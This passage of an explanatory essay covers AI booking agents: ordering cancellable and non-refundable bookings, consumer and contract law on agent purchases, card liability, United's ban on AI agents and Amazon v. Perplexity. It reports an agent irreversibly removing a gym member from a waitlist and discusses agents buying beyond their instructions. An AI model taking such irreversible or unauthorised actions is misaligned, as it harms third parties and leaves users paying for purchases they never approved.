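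Suppose the agent has found a non-refundable $780 flight and a $600 room with free cancellation, $1,380 in total. If it reserves the room first and the flight then sells out, it cancels the room and the traveller pays nothing. If it buys the flight first and the room then sells out, the traveller has a $780 ticket and must find another room. If the cheapest one left costs $750, the trip will cost $1,530, which is over the limit.

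The comparison depends on two numbers. Let f be the chance that the second booking fails, and k the part of the first booking's price that the traveller can't recover. If the traveller would give up the trip rather than exceed the budget, the expected loss is:

f × k

With a 5% chance of failure either way, the expected loss is $0 (0.05 × $0) for booking the room first and $39 (0.05 × $780) for booking the flight first.

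The agent should therefore usually make the cancellable booking first, but there are exceptions. Suppose cancelling the room costs $100, only one seat is left on the flight, and there is a 30% chance that somebody takes it while the agent fills in the hotel's form. The city has plenty of rooms, so the chance of losing the room is only 1%. Booking the room first now has an expected loss of $30, compared with $7.80 for booking the flight first.

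Software designers sometimes use the word "pivot" for the step after which a task can't be undone. The agent should do the steps it can cancel before the pivot, and the steps it can repeat until they work, such as adding the trip to a calendar, after it. Just before the pivot, the agent should check that the room is still reserved and the fare hasn't changed. This is also the best time to ask the user to approve the whole trip.

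If the only affordable room is non-refundable too, neither booking can safely be made first. The agent can look for a temporary hold on one of them, or explain the risk and let the traveller decide. It also needs to track cancellation deadlines so that it can cancel while doing so is still free.

### Why a lost waitlist place is different

Bird's agent removed another gym member from a waitlist and couldn't put them back because the booking software didn't allow it. Better software would not have solved the whole problem.

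A waitlist place is valuable because a place in the class may open while someone holds it. Suppose the agent removes the first person on Monday, a place in the class opens on Tuesday and goes to the second person, and the agent restores the list on Wednesday. The first person is back at the top of the list but has missed the place in the class. The gym would have to take it from the second person, who got it fairly, to give it to them. Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example has the same difficulty, because other people have acted in the meantime.

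Money may not make up for the loss either. A fair payment would depend on how likely the person was to get into the class and how much they wanted it, and the agent knows neither. The person may not know they have lost anything, in which case they can't ask for payment. A saga counts as complete once its compensating action has run, whether or not the person it harmed is any better off.

### When the law allows a cancellation

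Some mistaken flight bookings can be undone under a US Department of Transportation rule, which requires airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. The rule covers most scheduled flights to, from and within the United States, including those of foreign airlines. The customer must have booked at least a week before departure, and the airline chooses which of the two options to offer. The airline doesn't have to change the ticket for free, so a traveller with the wrong date may have to cancel and buy again at the current fare.

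An agent can easily lose this protection. The rule doesn't require online travel agencies to offer the same terms, so an agent that saves $15 by booking through one may give up the right to cancel a $780 mistake. The department's advice to passengers also excludes tickets booked through other third-party agents. "Agents" here probably means businesses that sell tickets, not software that fills in the airline's own form for a passenger, but an airline might argue otherwise.

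If the airline offers free cancellation for 24 hours, the traveller can get a refund on a non-refundable flight within a day of booking. If they learn of the purchase immediately, they have the full day to notice that the flight is in June instead of May. If the agent pays just as they take off on a ten-hour flight, and they see its report only after landing, they have 14 hours left. If the agent reports purchases only in a weekly summary, the cancellation period will usually have ended before they see it.

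The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive lets consumers withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide an online function for doing so. But the right doesn't cover hotels, car rental, catering or leisure services booked for a specific date or period. According to the directive's preamble, this is because the business has set aside capacity that it may find difficult to fill. A separate exclusion covers passenger transport, including flights.

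Two of its other protections do apply to flights. If a seller adds an extra through a pre-ticked box, the consumer can claim the money back, which would cover insurance that an agent failed to untick. The final button must also make clear that pressing it creates an obligation to pay, or the consumer isn't bound. In a 2022 case about hotel rooms reserved through Booking.com, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count. So if an agent completes a booking by pressing "Continue", its user might not be bound by the contract. Whether somebody from Boston could rely on any of this depends on which country's law governs the booking.

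### Is the traveller bound by the agent's booking?

American law largely prevents a traveller with no right to cancel from arguing that there was never a contract because no human agreed to this flight. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The airline's website is one electronic agent and the traveller's software can be the other. A federal law on electronic signatures has a similar provision, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

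Under Section 10, an individual who makes a mistake with a seller's automated system can escape the result if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the mistake promptly, return whatever they received and not have benefited from it. This helps a person who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no review page. It probably doesn't help the Lisbon traveller, because most airlines show a review page before payment and the section refers to errors made by an individual. The official commentary treats an electronic agent's error as a system error, which falls under any security procedure the parties agreed on or the ordinary law of mistake.

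Under the ordinary law, a passenger's case depends heavily on what the seller had reason to know. An airline that sells one seat for Wednesday can't tell that the passenger needed to leave on Tuesday, but if it sells the same passenger two seats on the same flight within a minute, it has good reason to suspect an error. The passenger therefore has a much better case over a duplicate ticket than over a ticket for the wrong day.

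The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, reached a similar position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result is unexpected. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

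Courts have had little opportunity to apply these ideas to language models. The best-known decision on a mistake between automated systems, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), comes from Singapore. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. The Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and intended, since the program did only what its code determined. It held that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. That approach is hard to apply to a booking agent, because nobody at Meta or OpenAI chose the traveller's Wednesday flight or knew that it existed.

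It is fairly well established that a seller can hold the user to an agent's ordinary purchase. Lawyers can still argue about whether the user is bound by purchases far outside their instructions, and whether the user can recover the loss from the agent's maker. Recovery from the maker would depend on its terms of service and on local consumer and negligence law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. But it would not cover a wasted fare, because it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data.

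### Can the bank take the money back?

US federal law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. It defines unauthorised use as use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. A traveller who gave an agent a card to book flights would find it hard to show that a wrong booking meets that definition.

A user may also have to pay when an agent exceeds its instructions. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a man use its fuel card for its executives' flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company liable because giving him the card had given him apparent authority to make the purchases. If courts apply the same rule to AI agents, a user who tells an agent to search but not buy could still have to pay for what it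 buys.

For debit cards and bank accounts, the rules on unauthorised transfers don't protect a customer against transfers by a person they gave the means of access to, until they tell the bank that this person is no longer authorised. Regulators wrote this with relatives and employees in mind, and it is unclear whether an AI agent, or the company behind it, counts as such a person. If a customer stops trusting an agent, it is safer to tell the bank as well as disconnect the agent.

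Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) reports that banks consider users responsible for purchases made by an agent they authorised. Its source is Aaron Painter, chief executive of the security firm Nametag, who also argues that agents should verify the user's identity again before buying. The article doesn't cite a bank's written policy or a decided dispute, so it is better evidence of what customers may be told than of what the law requires. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Painter recommends giving the agent a separate account with a small balance, which limits the loss whatever the bank decides.

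Customers can still dispute a charge for something the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If the hotel has no room when the traveller arrives, the traveller can dispute the charge even if an agent made the booking. Disputes are harder to resolve when the agent ordered the wrong thing and the seller delivered exactly that.

### United's ban

Some sellers don't want bookings from AI agents at all. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines prohibited the use of AI agents to make, modify or service a booking. The ban is in its contract of carriage, the terms passengers accept when they buy a ticket. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the contract's definition of an agent, which includes AI assistants and AI-enabled browsers that search for or book United's products, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its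 actions". A traveller who uses an agent could therefore break the contract even if they check every detail and approve the payment.

CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that the airline gave two main reasons, security risks and a possible breach of federal rules. An agent needs personal and payment details to book, so the security concern is real. The federal rules seem to relate to check-in in particular. Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, reports that passengers must make certain safety declarations at check-in, which United believes they can't leave to an automated system.

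That would justify making passengers check in for themselves, but it doesn't explain a ban on searching for flights. Schlappig objects that the wording is broad enough to catch tools that look for seats available with frequent-flyer points, and questions whether protecting customers is the real motive. Cross reports that Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers. Both motives could be real, but the ban on supervised agents fits Kirby's commercial motive better, because supervision makes a wrong booking less likely without bringing customers to the airline's own site.

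Cross also reports that United has reserved the right to cancel reservations that break the rule, so a saga has to allow for a confirmed booking being cancelled later. An agent might book the Lisbon traveller on United via Newark, wait for the confirmation and then pay for a non-refundable room. If United cancelled the ticket a week later, the traveller would have a room and no flight. Under UETA, the agent can bind the traveller to terms that no human has read, including a term that forbids using the agent.

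### Does the user's permission suffice?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American case on whether a website can block an agent that a customer has authorized. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal law against hacking) and a similar California law.

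In March 2026 a district court in California ordered Perplexity to stop accessing Amazon's site while the case continued. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted that order on 4 August, but for a different reason. To break the federal law, a defendant must "access" a computer. Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* that it was the user who accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges also noted that Amazon's reading of the law could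 expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity, and doubted that Congress had intended this.

The court therefore did not decide whether a customer's permission can replace the site's. It found only that Perplexity probably wasn't the one who needed permission. The opinion expressly leaves open other claims against Perplexity, including in tort, and a footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users. If they are the ones accessing the site, a company that forbids agents might have a claim against them instead.

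On 10 September, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's attempt to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law. Amazon had also begun to block Meta's agent Muse, whose users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had accepted. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords.

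Amazon argues that agents should respect a business's decision on whether to take part, as online travel agencies do with the airlines whose tickets they sell. That comparison suits an agency that markets tickets to the public, but a traveller's own agent is closer to an assistant using the traveller's computer, and nobody expects an assistant to get the airline's consent. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, takes this view, arguing that users operate the tool. Amazon has a stronger case that agents should identify themselves, because a shop can't check the authority of an agent it doesn't recognise.

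The ruling may protect the newer agents less than it protects Comet. Muse and OpenAI's dots run on computers in the cloud, so a machine run by the agent's company may connect directly to the shop. The judges relied on the fact that Perplexity's computers did not connect directly to Amazon, and said they weren't deciding what would happen if Perplexity controlled its assistant in a way that gained entry to Amazon's servers. A court could still decide that the user is accessing the site, since the cloud computer acts on the user's request, but it would need a further argument.
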